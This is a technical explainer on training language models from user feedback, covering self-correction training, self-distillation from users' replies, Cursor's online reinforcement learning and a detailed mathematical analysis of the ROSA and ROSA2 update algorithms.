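Kumar and colleagues report that the original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between its first and second attempts, while the trained model's rose by 4.4. Most of this 15.6-point gain in self-correction comes from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Of the 500 problems, the original model fixed 23 on its second attempt and spoiled 79, while the trained model fixed 29 and spoiled 7. On HumanEval, a programming test, the share of problems the model repaired rose from 7.9% to 15.2% with training.

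Both parts of the design helped. The improvement between attempts on the mathematics problems fell from 4.4 to 2.2 points without the first stage, and to 2.6 without the bonus. However, before the second attempt the model received only a standard message that there might be an error. So the experiment tested whether a model can find its own mistakes, which is harder in one respect than acting on a user's explanation. It also covered only one round of correction.

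*MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart, found the same collapse. Under one training scheme, the model repeated its first program in 63% of cases, while a two-stage scheme similar to SCoRe's preserved its ability to correct itself. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) first trains a model to revise its answers, which often makes them extremely long, and then adds a step that trains it to produce the improved answer directly.

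Abbasloo and Cheng's results are less flattering to SCoRe. They trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with it, and accuracy improved on both. They then gave the models objections to their answers, some sound and some not, to see whether they could tell the difference. The results for Qwen3-8B, with the same answers and objections for every version, were:

| | Keeps a right answer against a wrong objection | Adopts the right answer from a sound objection |
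|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.4% | 84.0% |
| SCoRe | 49.6% | 88.3% |
| Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 58.3% |

SCoRe made the model slightly more willing to change its answer, whether or not it should. In Self-Disagreement, Abbasloo and Cheng's own method, the model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, judges the argument and answers again. It earns rewards for correct answers and for judging the argument correctly. This improved the model's overall judgement, but it accepted far fewer sound objections, so a user with a valid objection might well find the original model easier to correct.

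### Using the user's next message as a teacher

The methods described so far need problems with known answers, which deployment logs rarely contain. The logs do contain users' replies to the model's responses. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn these replies into a training signal through self-distillation, in which a model with extra information teaches a copy of itself without that information.

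The method takes a conversation *x*, the model's reply *y* and the user's next message *o*. The system runs the model over the same reply twice, once with only *x* in the context and once with *o* added as a hint about what the user wants. For each token *y*ᵢ, it computes

*A*ᵢ = ln[π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, earlier tokens) / π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, earlier tokens)],

where π is the model's probability. A positive value makes the token more likely in future, and a negative value makes it less likely.

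Suppose the assistant gave `bw_adjust` a probability of 0.8 when it wrote the plotting call, but would have given it 0.05 after reading "Wrong, we are on an older Seaborn. Use `bw`." Its value is ln(0.05/0.8) ≈ −2.77. For the name of the plotting function, which the user did not dispute, the two probabilities are about the same, so the value is close to zero. The values therefore show which part of the reply was faulty, which a single reward for the whole reply cannot do. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a more formal email, and informal words such as "Hey" get strongly negative values. When the user changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the probabilities of almost all the words in the email stay about the same.

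Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B's IFEval score rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. These gains are modest, and the conversations came from a collection selected for feedback. With a random sample of conversations, the gains were smaller and one score for mathematics and coding fell slightly. The recorded replies also came from models other than those being trained, a mismatch that RISE was designed to avoid.

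In a second test, the model updated as it went, using replies from a simulated user who preferred short, casual summaries. After 50 exchanges, its summaries beat the original model's in more than 85% of comparisons. The same language model played the user and judged the results, which probably made the task easier than pleasing a real person.

The weakness of this approach is that the teacher has information the student lacks. In the Seaborn case, the teacher favors `bw` because its context shows that the user has an older version. The student has to favor `bw` without that information, which amounts to guessing that anyone who asks for a violin plot has an old version. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) reduces this gap by giving both copies the same maintained description of the user. Only the teacher sees the next message, but the student can use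 the description to infer the preference. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* lists several other ways to train on logs and argues for sorting the feedback first.

How much the model learns also depends on what the teacher sees. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared a teacher that saw a step-by-step critique of the model's work with one that saw a correct solution. Results were 5.27 points better with the critique. A separate solution differs in wording and approach throughout, so it pushes the model to change even the steps it got right. For the same reason, a user who points out the faulty line may provide better training data than one who pastes in a finished script.

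In *MAIGO* (2026), when the student replies partway through a conversation, it has the full history in its context, while the teacher has only the user's messages. This trains the model to behave as if its earlier replies were absent, which builds some of the benefit of a fresh start into the weights.

### Turning experience into lessons, and lessons into weights

A single reply from a user may show that an answer was wrong without revealing a general rule. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, have the model extract such rules from many attempts before any training takes place. Their method, developed at Microsoft Research, runs in a loop:

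1. The deployed model works on tasks, and the system records its actions and the text it receives in response.
2. The model reads one recording and writes one or two general lessons. It then reads the next recording along with the lessons so far, and adds new ones. In the main format, this continues for 25 or 50 recordings. The system repeats the whole process ten times with different random seeds, which produces ten lists.
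3. The system takes a second set of recordings and cuts each one off just before every action by the model. Each cut gives a situation in which the model has to decide what to do.
4. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives one of the lists in its context. The student receives only the situation. It writes a reply, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The developer deploys the trained student, which produces recordings for the next round.

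For a situation *x*, a list of lessons *e* and a student reply *y* of *n* tokens, the loss is

*L* = (1/*n*) Σₜ KL(π_student(· | *x*, *y* before *t*) ‖ π_teacher(· | *e*, *x*, *y* before *t*)).

The loss is zero when the student, without the lessons, assigns the same probabilities as the teacher does with them. The student generates the replies, so the teacher's probabilities correct it on the kinds of text it produces. Each training reply is a single turn that starts from a recorded situation, so the developer never needs access to the user's computer. Neither stage uses a reward or human ratings.

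Dong and colleagues tested the method on two small text games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3 by 3 grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a 6 by 6 grid. The prompt doesn't include the rules, so the model has to work them out from feedback, such as a message that it has hit a wall. The table gives the share of games won after the first round.

| Model and game | No lessons | Lessons in the context | After training on the lessons |
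|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Sokoban | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake, its own lessons | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake, lessons from Qwen3-4B | 7.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% |

Writing the lessons down is essential. When the researchers used the raw Sokoban recordings instead, the model won 10.9% of games with a recording in the context and 7.8% after training. Lessons from a larger model helped less than the model's own, possibly because they described strategies the smaller model could not carry out.

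Training also gave better results than keeping the lessons in the context, where performance stopped improving as the list grew. More rounds of training improved results further, and by the third round Qwen3-1.7B's replies in Frozen Lake were about 30% shorter. Its IFEval score stayed close to the original, but fell when the researchers used more traditional distillation, in which the student imitates replies written by the teacher.

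These results show that the loop works when every player faces the same hidden rules. A lesson about holes in the ice is true on every map, so training it into shared weights does no harm. The tests included no human users, whose corrections are often true only for one person or project. The method does not check whether a lesson is true, but the lists of lessons are readable, so a developer could remove bad ones before training.

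### Retraining on live users every few hours

Cursor frequently retrains Tab, its commercial model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a September 2025 company post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trains the model on whether users accept its suggestions.

In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

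0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore earns the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. Programmers saw far fewer unwanted suggestions, which is useful but different from getting better code. A high acceptance rate can also mislead. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing on this rate for its Copilot assistant could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so the company began to measure how much of the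 accepted text stays in the code.

Composer, the Cursor model with the five-hour cycle, writes and edits code on request. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. In a comparison between groups of users, Jackson and colleagues found that its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The company gives no margins of error or starting values, so it is hard to judge how noticeable these changes were. But the comparison shows how real users behaved, which most research can't do because it uses simulated users.

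Cursor retrains its model often so that the feedback is about the version in training, or one very close to it. A monthly cycle would train the model on the mistakes of a version it had long since replaced. Frequent retraining is similar in this way to an in-conversation update, which learns from an answer the current model has just given.

Otherwise, it is ordinary training before a release, because each update draws on many users' feedback. Jackson and colleagues say that even fresh feedback is noisy, and that the model needs large batches of it to make progress. An update during a conversation relies on one user's reply, so it cannot average out a mistaken or ambiguous complaint.

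### What a shared model can learn from one user

Training suits behaviour that helps almost everyone, such as dropping a requirement once the user cancels it. Corrections from one group of users can then spare others from making the same ones. The developer can also compare the new version with the old one and reject the new one if it is worse. Training on the model's own attempts reduces the mismatch in mistakes that Wei and colleagues cite as a drawback, but generating and scoring those attempts takes more computation.

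Training before or between releases cannot adapt the model to one user straight away. Even in Cursor's cycle, the Seaborn complaint would have little influence among billions of tokens. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, in which one correction would make up a larger share of the feedback.

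## How a rejected answer becomes a weight update

To update the model's weights, ROSA (Optimum-Referenced One-Step Adaptation), the algorithm by Wei and colleagues, needs only a number that records whether the user accepted the answer. The system first calculates the best policy given that feedback, then takes one step towards that policy.

A conversation proceeds as follows:

1. The model generates an answer from its current weights and the conversation so far.
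2. The system converts the user's reaction into a reward *r*. If the user accepts the answer, *r* is +1 and the process ends.
3. If the user rejects the answer, *r* is −1, and the system calculates a target policy that gives this answer a lower probability.
4. The system solves for a small weight change that moves the model towards the target, and applies it.
5. The model answers again with the new weights and the user's reply in its context.

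The main tests allow up to ten turns. An acceptance ends the conversation, so every update in those tests follows a rejection.

### The target policy

The first Seaborn example compared two possible policies by their expected reward minus a KL penalty. ROSA finds the best of all possible policies by the same measure. If *p* is the current policy, the score of a new policy *q* is

*J*(*q*) = E[*r*(*y*)] − β · KL(*q* ‖ *p*),

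where E is the average over answers *y* drawn from *q*, and β is the weight of the penalty. The best policy, which serves as the target *T*, has a simple formula:

*T*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*.

The number *Z* is the sum of *p*(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that no policy does better, substitute this formula into the score, which becomes

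*J*(*q*) = β · ln *Z* − β · KL(*q* ‖ *T*).

The first term does not depend on *q*. The divergence in the second term is zero when *q* equals *T* and positive otherwise, so *T* has the highest score.

In the Seaborn example, the assistant wrote `bw_adjust` with probability 0.8 and `bw` with probability 0.2, and their rewards were −1 and +1. With β = 1, the target policy gives them probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. It scores −0.18, slightly better than the even policy's −0.22.

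That calculation uses a reward for both answers, but a user normally reacts to only one. ROSA therefore gives every other answer a reward of zero. If *y* is now the answer the user judged, the normalising number becomes

*Z* = 1 − (1 − exp(*r*/β)) · *p*(*y*).

The target multiplies the probability of that answer by exp(*r*/β)/*Z* and divides all the others by *Z*. After a rejection, *Z* is less than 1, so the probabilities of all the other answers rise by the same factor. For the Seaborn assistant, rejecting `bw_adjust` now gives a target of 0.60 and 0.40. The update is weaker because the user's advice to use `bw` reaches the model only as text.

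### Two rejections in a row

Suppose β = 1 and the model can give three answers. A and B are wrong, and C is right. The user first rejects A, so exp(−1) ≈ 0.368 and *Z* = 1 − 0.632 · 0.60 ≈ 0.621. The target for A is 0.60 · 0.368/0.621 ≈ 0.356, and the target for C is 0.15/0.621 ≈ 0.242. If the model reaches each target exactly, the probabilities develop like this:

| | A (wrong) | B (wrong) | C (right) |
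|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| After the user rejects A | 0.356 | 0.403 | 0.242 |
| After the user rejects B | 0.477 | 0.199 | 0.324 |
| After the user rejects A again | 0.251 | 0.285 | 0.464 |

When the user rejects B, A's probability rises and A becomes the most likely answer again, even though the user has already rejected it. The second update gives A a reward of zero, the same as any answer without feedback, so A can gain probability when another answer loses it. The first rejection still has an effect, because A started this round at 0.356 instead of 0.600.

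Each rejection makes C more likely, but it carries no information about which of the remaining answers is correct. When the user rejects A, the probabilities of B and C rise in the same proportion, so B stays five-thirds as likely as C. The relative probabilities of the remaining answers still come from the existing model, so a correct answer that starts at one in a million would rise to only 1.6 in a million after the first rejection.

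If the model samples each answer at random from its current probabilities, the updates still raise its chance of reaching C within three attempts from 39% to about 55%. But a model that ruled out each rejected answer would always reach C by the third attempt, and ROSA's target approaches this rule as β approaches zero. A larger β keeps more probability on a rejected answer, which helps when the user rejected it by mistake.

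Wei and colleagues argue that the probability taken from a rejected answer goes mostly to other plausible answers, because the model's training has already made nonsense unlikely. The formula supports this, but plausible wrong answers gain probability too. They also tried a version that generates four answers per turn and, if all four are wrong, averages their updates. It solved slightly more problems but took almost four times as long.

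### From the target to the weights

The target is a set of probabilities, and the system still has to find weights that produce them. It treats the model as approximately linear for small changes. If *g* is the gradient of the rejected answer's probability, a weight change Δθ alters that probability by about *g* · Δθ. The system wants this to equal

*d* = *T*(*y*) − *p*(*y*),

the gap between the target and the current probability. For the first rejection of A, *d* is 0.356 − 0.600 = −0.244.

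This is one equation with thousands of unknowns, so it has many solutions. The smallest is

Δθ = *d* · *g* / ‖*g*‖²,

where ‖*g*‖² is the sum of the squares of the gradient's components. The change has the same direction as an ordinary gradient step. The formula sets its length, which a developer would otherwise choose through a learning rate. ROSA uses the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve large systems of linear equations. With only one equation, that method reaches this solution in its first iteration.

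To illustrate the approximation, suppose the three answers have adjustable scores, and each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The gradient of A's probability with respect to the scores is (0.24, −0.15, −0.09), and the formula lowers A's score by 0.67 and raises the other two by 0.42 and 0.25.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.356 | 0.403 | 0.242 |
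| Result of the linear step | 0.351 | 0.431 | 0.219 |

A ends close to its target. The equation refers only to A, so B, the leading wrong alternative, gains the most and gets more than its share, while C gets less than its share.

Wei and colleagues compared ROSA with a more direct method, which estimates the gradient of the score *J* from a single answer and follows it. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the direct method raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-0.6B by about one percentage point, while ROSA raised it by about 25. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the target policy. But the gradient of the KL penalty is zero at the start of each update, so after a rejection the direct method's step has the same direction as ROSA's and differs only in length. The direct method may therefore have done worse mainly because its steps were too short.

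In *Words & Weights*, Wei and colleagues use the same target for ROSA2 but write the loss in terms of log-probabilities. The gradient gives each sampled answer a weight of exp(*r*/β)/*Z*. This works as an average over many answers because a rejected answer gets a lower weight than the rest. But the weight is always positive, so applying the formula to a single rejected answer would make that answer more likely. A system with only one answer needs a comparison, such as the gap between the target and the current policy, to move the answer's probability in the right direction.

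### Whole answers and single tokens

The example and ROSA's equations both treat each answer as a single item. In a language model, the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Wei and colleagues' paper does not specify how the algorithm gets from whole answers to tokens, and neither does the README for their code, which lists separate scripts for two places where the update can be applied.

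The difference matters for long answers. If an answer has 500 tokens and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³. The formula for the weight change divides by ‖*g*‖², which contains the square of this probability, about 10⁻⁴⁶. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a number that small, so a working program probably uses logarithms or handles tokens separately.

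Logarithms also make the size of the step easier to see. Let *s* be the gradient of ln *p*(*y*), so that *g* = *p*(*y*) · *s*. For a very unlikely answer, *Z* is almost 1 and the gap *d* is about −(1 − exp(−1/β)) · *p*(*y*). The probability then cancels out:

Δθ ≈ −(1 − exp(−1/β)) · *s* / ‖*s*‖².

The weight change therefore does not shrink to zero for long answers, even though their probability is close to zero. With β = 1, the change lowers the answer's log-probability by about 0.63, which cuts the probability of that exact text nearly in half. If this reduction were spread evenly over 500 tokens, each token's probability would fall from 0.900 to about 0.899.

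The update affects tokens unevenly. Raising a token's score raises the logarithm of its probability *p* at a rate of 1 − *p*, which is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5 and only 0.001 for one with probability 0.999. The update therefore acts most strongly on tokens that the model was unsure about. These are often a sensible place to look for a mistake, but the update barely changes the probability of a wrong token that the model was confident about. The self-distillation method of Kleine Buening and colleagues avoids this problem by using the user's words to find the faulty tokens.

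Wei and colleagues tried values of β from 0.25 to 1.75 on MATH, and accuracy after ten turns was similar for all of them. The formula may also explain this, because β grows sevenfold over that range while 1 − exp(−1/β) falls only from 0.98 to 0.44.

### What the improvement theorem guarantees

Wei and colleagues also offer a proof that each update brings the model closer to what the user wants. They represent the user's wishes as an ideal policy *u* and measure the distance to it by KL(*u* ‖ *p*). If the model reaches the target exactly, this distance changes by

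ln *Z* − (*r*/β) · *u*(*y*).

After a rejection, *r* is −1 and the second term becomes +*u*(*y*)/β. If the ideal policy never gives the rejected answer, that term is zero. Since ln *Z* is negative after a rejection, the distance then falls by at least (1 − exp(−1/β)) · *p*(*y*). This guaranteed decrease is larger when the rejected answer was more likely.

In the three-answer example, the ideal policy always gives C, so the distance is −ln *p*(C). It falls from 1.90 to 1.42 when the user rejects A, and then to 1.13 when the user rejects B. The second rejection reduces the distance even though A regains probability, because C becomes more likely after each rejection.

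At least one version of the paper states the guaranteed reduction as *u*(*y*)/β instead. Its proof assumes a reward of +1 and a *Z* of at most 1, but a reward of +1 makes *Z* greater than 1, so the bound doesn't follow. Even if it did, it would guarantee no reduction for an answer the user would never accept. The version above holds, but only under three conditions.

**The rejection must be reliable.** If the user rejects C by mistake, C's probability falls from 0.15 to 0.06 and the distance rises by 0.90, almost twice as much as it falls after a correct rejection of A. The theorem also covers users who would accept an answer some of the time. For such a user, rejecting A brings the model closer to the ideal policy only if that policy gives A with a probability below 0.48.

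Rejections can be wrong even when a program makes them. In the paper's worked example, a small Qwen model must convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. On the first turn, the model correctly concludes that the answer should be (3, π/2), but the system treats the attempt as a failure. The automatic checker reads only an answer inside a special box, and the model's text was probably cut off before it wrote one. By the third turn, the model with ROSA writes a section headed "Final Answer". The model needed to learn to finish in the required format, but the update lowered the probability of a text that contained the right mathematics.

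An ambiguous request causes a similar problem, because the answer may fit the request as written but not what the user meant. Lowering that answer's probability then teaches the model the wrong lesson. Wei and colleagues describe this as overfitting to noisy prompts, and it is their main reason for ROSA2's rewriting step.

**The update must be exact.** The linear step only approximates the target, so Wei and colleagues give a further bound for the model that the step actually produces. It subtracts the gains from all the updates and adds an error term,

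(*L*/2) · Σ ‖Δθ‖²,

where *L* limits how sharply the policy can change with the weights. The bound shows progress only when the gains are larger than the errors. They argue that the errors stay small because a long answer has a low probability, which limits the size of the weight change. For the smallest solution above, this isn't right, because the probability cancels out. As answers get longer, the guaranteed gain shrinks towards zero but the error term does not. The paper acknowledges that its results over 20 turns do not show that the conditions hold at every update.

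The theorem compares the old and new policies on the same text. In a conversation, the failed answer and the user's reply become part of the context before the next attempt, and the theorem doesn't account for their effect.

Even when all three conditions hold, the theorem guarantees almost no improvement for a long answer. For the 500-token answer with β = 1, the guaranteed reduction in distance to the ideal policy is only about 10⁻²³. This is because the target lowers the probability of only one exact text. The same wrong answer with a comma moved is a different answer under the theorem, with a reward of zero, and its target probability rises slightly.

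Any noticeable improvement must therefore come from shared parameters. The weights that make one text likely also make similar texts likely, so a change that makes the rejected text less likely usually does the same to close variants. This is probably how ROSA improves results in the experiments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee improvement. A right answer may share most of its tokens with the wrong one, so the same weight change could make it less likely too.

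The guarantee is more meaningful when shorter pieces of text are judged. If each token again has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token reasoning step has a probability of 0.12, and rejecting it guarantees a reduction of about 0.08. Wei and colleagues tested a version in which GPT-5.2 judges each step of a solution and the update applies only to a faulty step. This version solved more problems in fewer turns than the one that judges final answers. But the judge also supplied much more information, and ordinary users are unlikely to mark an answer step by step.

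### Where the change goes

Wei and colleagues change the model only at its end. After processing the text, the model has a final internal state *h*, a list of several thousand numbers. The output layer multiplies this list by a large matrix to give every possible next token a score, and the scores determine each token's probability.

In one version, ROSA adds a LoRA adapter of rank 1 to the output layer. The adapter consists of two lists: *a*, with one number for each component of the internal state, and *b*, with one number for each token in the vocabulary. The score of token *v* changes by

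8 · (*a* · *h*) · *b*ᵥ,

where 8 is a fixed scaling factor. For Qwen3-8B, the two lists contain 4,096 and 151,936 numbers. Together they make up about 0.002% of the model's parameters, the share that Wei and colleagues report.

The list *b* is a single pattern of tokens to favour or avoid. The product *a* · *h* sets how strongly the pattern applies at each point in the answer, and can reverse it. In the Seaborn example, the model might split `bw_adjust` into `bw` and `_adjust`. The adapter could then learn to make `_adjust` less likely when the internal state resembles the one after `bw` in a plotting call. It has no second pattern for an unrelated correction, such as a different way to name colours, so every further update in the conversation has to modify the same two lists.

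The adapter's two lists, *a* and *b*, cannot both start at zero. A small change to either one alone would then have no effect, so the gradient would be zero and learning could not begin. LoRA usually starts one list at random values and the other at zero. If *b* starts at zero, the first update can change only *b*, which determines which tokens to favour. The values in *a*, which determine when to favour them, stay random until a later update.

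The other version leaves the output layer unchanged and adds a vector (4,096 numbers for Qwen3-8B) to the internal state just before it. If the system adds the same vector at every token, each token's score changes by a fixed amount throughout the answer. Lowering the score of `_adjust` would then make it less likely everywhere, including in code where it is correct. With the rank-1 adapter, the score changes can vary with the context.

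Neither version changes how the model processes the text before the output layer, so the update cannot improve how the model combines two earlier messages. A small update can still have a large effect, because every token the model writes becomes part of the text for the next one. If the model becomes slightly less likely to begin a solution by expanding an expression, it may factor the expression instead, and the rest of the solution will be different. The update can therefore lead the model to another line of reasoning that it was already able to follow.

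A change this narrow is also unlikely to do much damage within one conversation. Wei and colleagues updated Qwen3-0.6B ten times in a row on mathematics problems it kept failing. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 51.03% to 51.36%, and its average KL divergence from the original model was only 0.001.

### Related methods and earlier work

Other methods also change a model while it is in use, but take many steps to do so. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) needs no user feedback. The model answers each question many times, the system treats the most common answer as correct, and reinforcement learning makes that answer more likely. This can strengthen a mistake if the model makes it often. SLOT trains the model for several gradient steps to better predict the words of the question, changing only a vector added to the final internal state. ROSA's second version applies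 its update at this same location, following SLOT.

Neither TTRL nor SLOT learns from a rejection, so they solve a somewhat different problem from ROSA's. Wei and colleagues point out that repeated steps on a single example can damage the model, and that each step adds delay. In their comparison, TTRL took about 21 times as long as an ordinary conversation and SLOT about 8 times as long, compared with 1.8 times for ROSA.

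By about 2010, researchers were already updating neural language models during use, with a method called dynamic evaluation. After the model predicts the next part of a text, the system compares the prediction with the actual words and adjusts the weights with a gradient step before the model continues. This makes a name that appears early in a document easier to predict later. Adaptive machine translation is similar. When a translator corrects one of the system's sentences, the system trains on the corrected version before it translates the next one. Both methods have an advantage over ROSA because they learn from the correct words.

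## Turning a user's reply into a usable signal

ROSA's update rule takes a number as input, so software must first convert the user's written reply into one. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a user replies, "No, the tone is off and the answer still feels wrong." The software has to determine whether this is a rejection, how strong it is, which part of the answer it concerns, and whether it gives any basis for an update.

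### Checking against a known answer

In ROSA's main tests, as Wei and colleagues describe them, a program compares the model's boxed answer with the known solution and returns +1 or −1, so nothing has to interpret a user's reply. After a failure, the simulated user sends a fixed message: "Wrong answer, please rethink and try another way of thinking!"

Replacing this message with "Incorrect", or with a gentler request to review the steps, left ROSA's accuracy on MATH between 48.4% and 52.6%. This shows that the phrasing matters little, but because the reward was the same each time, it doesn't show that software can work out a reward from a user's words.

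An exact check works for math problems with published solutions and code with automatic tests. It could confirm that the Seaborn script runs, but not that the chart looks right.

### Grading by a model

A language model can grade answers that an exact check can't handle, and it can give partial credit. In one version of ROSA, Qwen3-30B-A3B reads the problem, the answer and the ideal solution, and returns a score between −1 and 1. In another, GPT-5.6 picks one of five scores. Wei and colleagues illustrate the scale with a triangle whose sides are 7, 10 and *x*², where *x* is a positive whole number, so *x* can be 2, 3 or 4.

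| Score | Answer |
|---|---|
| +1 | Correct reasoning and result |
| +0.5 | Correct reasoning, but the final line reads 2, 3 and 5 |
| +0.1 | Uses only one of the two limits on *x*² and answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| −0.5 | Reverses the rule about the sides of a triangle |
| −1 | Adds 7 and 10 and answers 17 |

Partial credit can make a wrong answer more likely on the next attempt. Because a separate check decides when the conversation ends, a wrong answer can earn +0.5 and the model is updated toward it before trying again. With β = 1, a wrong answer with probability 0.60 gets a target probability of 0.71, and the distance to a user who would never accept it grows by 0.33. ROSA's improvement theorem covers only rejections, so it does not apply here. The update may still help if it strengthens sound reasoning that the wrong answer shares with the right one.

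The table compares these scores with the step-by-step grading described earlier, on MATH, using Qwen3-0.6B and up to ten turns.

| Signal | Problems solved | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| No weight update | 26.0% | 8.9 |
| Right or wrong | 50.2% | 6.9 |
| Any score from −1 to 1 | 52.2% | 6.7 |
| Five-level score | 51.8% | 6.7 |
| A grade for each step | 60.4% | 5.8 |

Scoring the whole answer more finely adds at most two points, while locating the faulty step adds about ten. GPT-5.2 graded the steps, so the judge differs too. But whole-answer scores from the newer GPT-5.6 led to only 51.8%, which suggests a better judge does not explain most of the gain.

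### Fifty answers and five annotators

To check the five-level scale, Wei and colleagues had five people grade 50 answers to 50 MATH problems, ten that GPT-5.6 had scored at each level. The annotators saw the same reference solutions as GPT-5.6. All five agreed on 43 answers, and their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.92. GPT-5.6 matched 96.4% of the individual ratings and the majority rating on all 50 answers.

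This is a good result, but the sample is small. Even with 50 matches out of 50, the true rate of disagreement could be nearly 6% at 95% confidence. For any single score level, with ten matches out of ten, it could be as high as 26%.

The study also covers only a small part of the grading in ROSA's tests. It checked GPT-5.6's grading of mathematics when the model could see the solution, but in the main tests Qwen3-30B-A3B graded the answers and GPT-5.2 graded the steps. Wei and colleagues say that the study does not cover their test of personal preferences either. In that test, GPT-5.6 rated how well each answer suited a hidden persona on a scale from 1 to 5, and ROSA used (rating − 3)/2 as the reward. GPT-5.6's ratings also served as the final result, so some of the improvement may come from learning how GPT-5.6 rates answers. The study's annotators graded answers, so it does not show whether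 a model can interpret a user's reply.

### Judges without a solution

Most conversations have no reference solution, and judges are less reliable without one. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, which compared revisions made with and without a user's comments, also tested this. In one part of the test, the researchers planted errors in good answers. For example, they removed the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones.

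Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the two revisions without seeing the comment. When only the revision made with the comment had fixed the error, the judge should always have preferred it. It preferred that revision in 54.6% of cases when a large model wrote the revisions and 80.9% when a small model did. With comments from real users, the figures were 34% and 54%. The real-user figures are uncertain because a model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and its decisions agreed poorly with human checks.

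This seems to happen partly because models overlook the same errors when judging as when revising. Gemini 3 Flash chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, but 72.2% of the time for errors it needed a comment to fix.

The verdict can also depend on whether the judge sees the user's reply. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared answers that drew a user's complaint with the assistant's next answers. A reward model preferred the later answer in 58% of cases when it saw the complaint, but in only 25% when it did not. A judge that doesn't see the reply may therefore reward the answer the user rejected.

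### Reading satisfaction from ordinary replies

Software can also look for approval or dissatisfaction in the reply itself. Liu and colleagues use one category for praise and four for negative feedback: the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, explains how to correct it, or asks for something missing. They labelled every user message after the first in just over 100 conversations. In WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with GPT models, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback, and praise was rare.

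Automatic detection was much weaker. GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. Newer models probably do better. A system like ROSA would make no update if it missed a complaint, but a false alarm would lead it to make a good answer less likely.

Some replies contain both positive and negative feedback, such as "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that users often praised the model for going along with improper requests. Other users politely thank an assistant for failed work or reward flattery.

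The content of a complaint is not always useful for training. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model use complaints to write better answers, then trained on those answers. The training improved results on the short questions in MT-Bench, but not on the longer, more complex ones in WildBench.

### ROSA2's two streams

ROSA2 uses the reply's content and the reward separately. One stream rewrites the text, and the other changes the weights. After each rejected answer, the system works as follows:

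1. It receives a reward of −1 and the user's reply, if there is one.
2. The base model criticises the failed answer and uses this criticism to rewrite the reply as a clear instruction. Without a reply, it writes an instruction from the criticism alone.
3. At the same time, the system calculates ROSA's target policy from the failed answer and the reward, and updates a rank-1 adapter.
4. The failed answer and the new instruction join the conversation, and the model answers again with the updated adapter.

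For the complaint about tone, Wei and colleagues give a rewritten instruction that asks the model to answer more concisely and neutrally and to recheck the factual claim.

Wei and colleagues say that the rewriting gives the weight update cleaner material to learn from. However, only updates after the first can benefit. Both streams work on the same failed answer, so the first update uses a response to the user's original, unclarified request. By the time of later updates, the model has answered a rewritten instruction.

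The new instruction also does not limit the current weight change to the part of the answer that was wrong. If the facts were right and only the tone was wrong, the whole answer still gets −1, and the update makes text with correct facts less likely. The instruction may also contain guesses, such as a request for a shorter answer, which this user never made. In the published algorithm, the rewritten version replaces the user's words in the conversation, so later attempts cannot return to the original if the rewrite was wrong.

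ROSA2 still needs an external reward. An exact check or a test program supplies it on the main benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 plays the user in a test of open-ended dialogue. Neither setup shows that software can turn a real person's complaint into the right reward.

### Ambiguity or incapacity

The argument for using two streams is that an answer can fail either because the instruction was confusing or because the model lacked the ability. In a summary for the ICML conference, Wei and colleagues write that updating the weights after a confusing instruction may teach the model a misunderstanding, which they call the overfitting trap. Rewriting the instruction will not help if the model lacked the ability, which they call the deficit trap.

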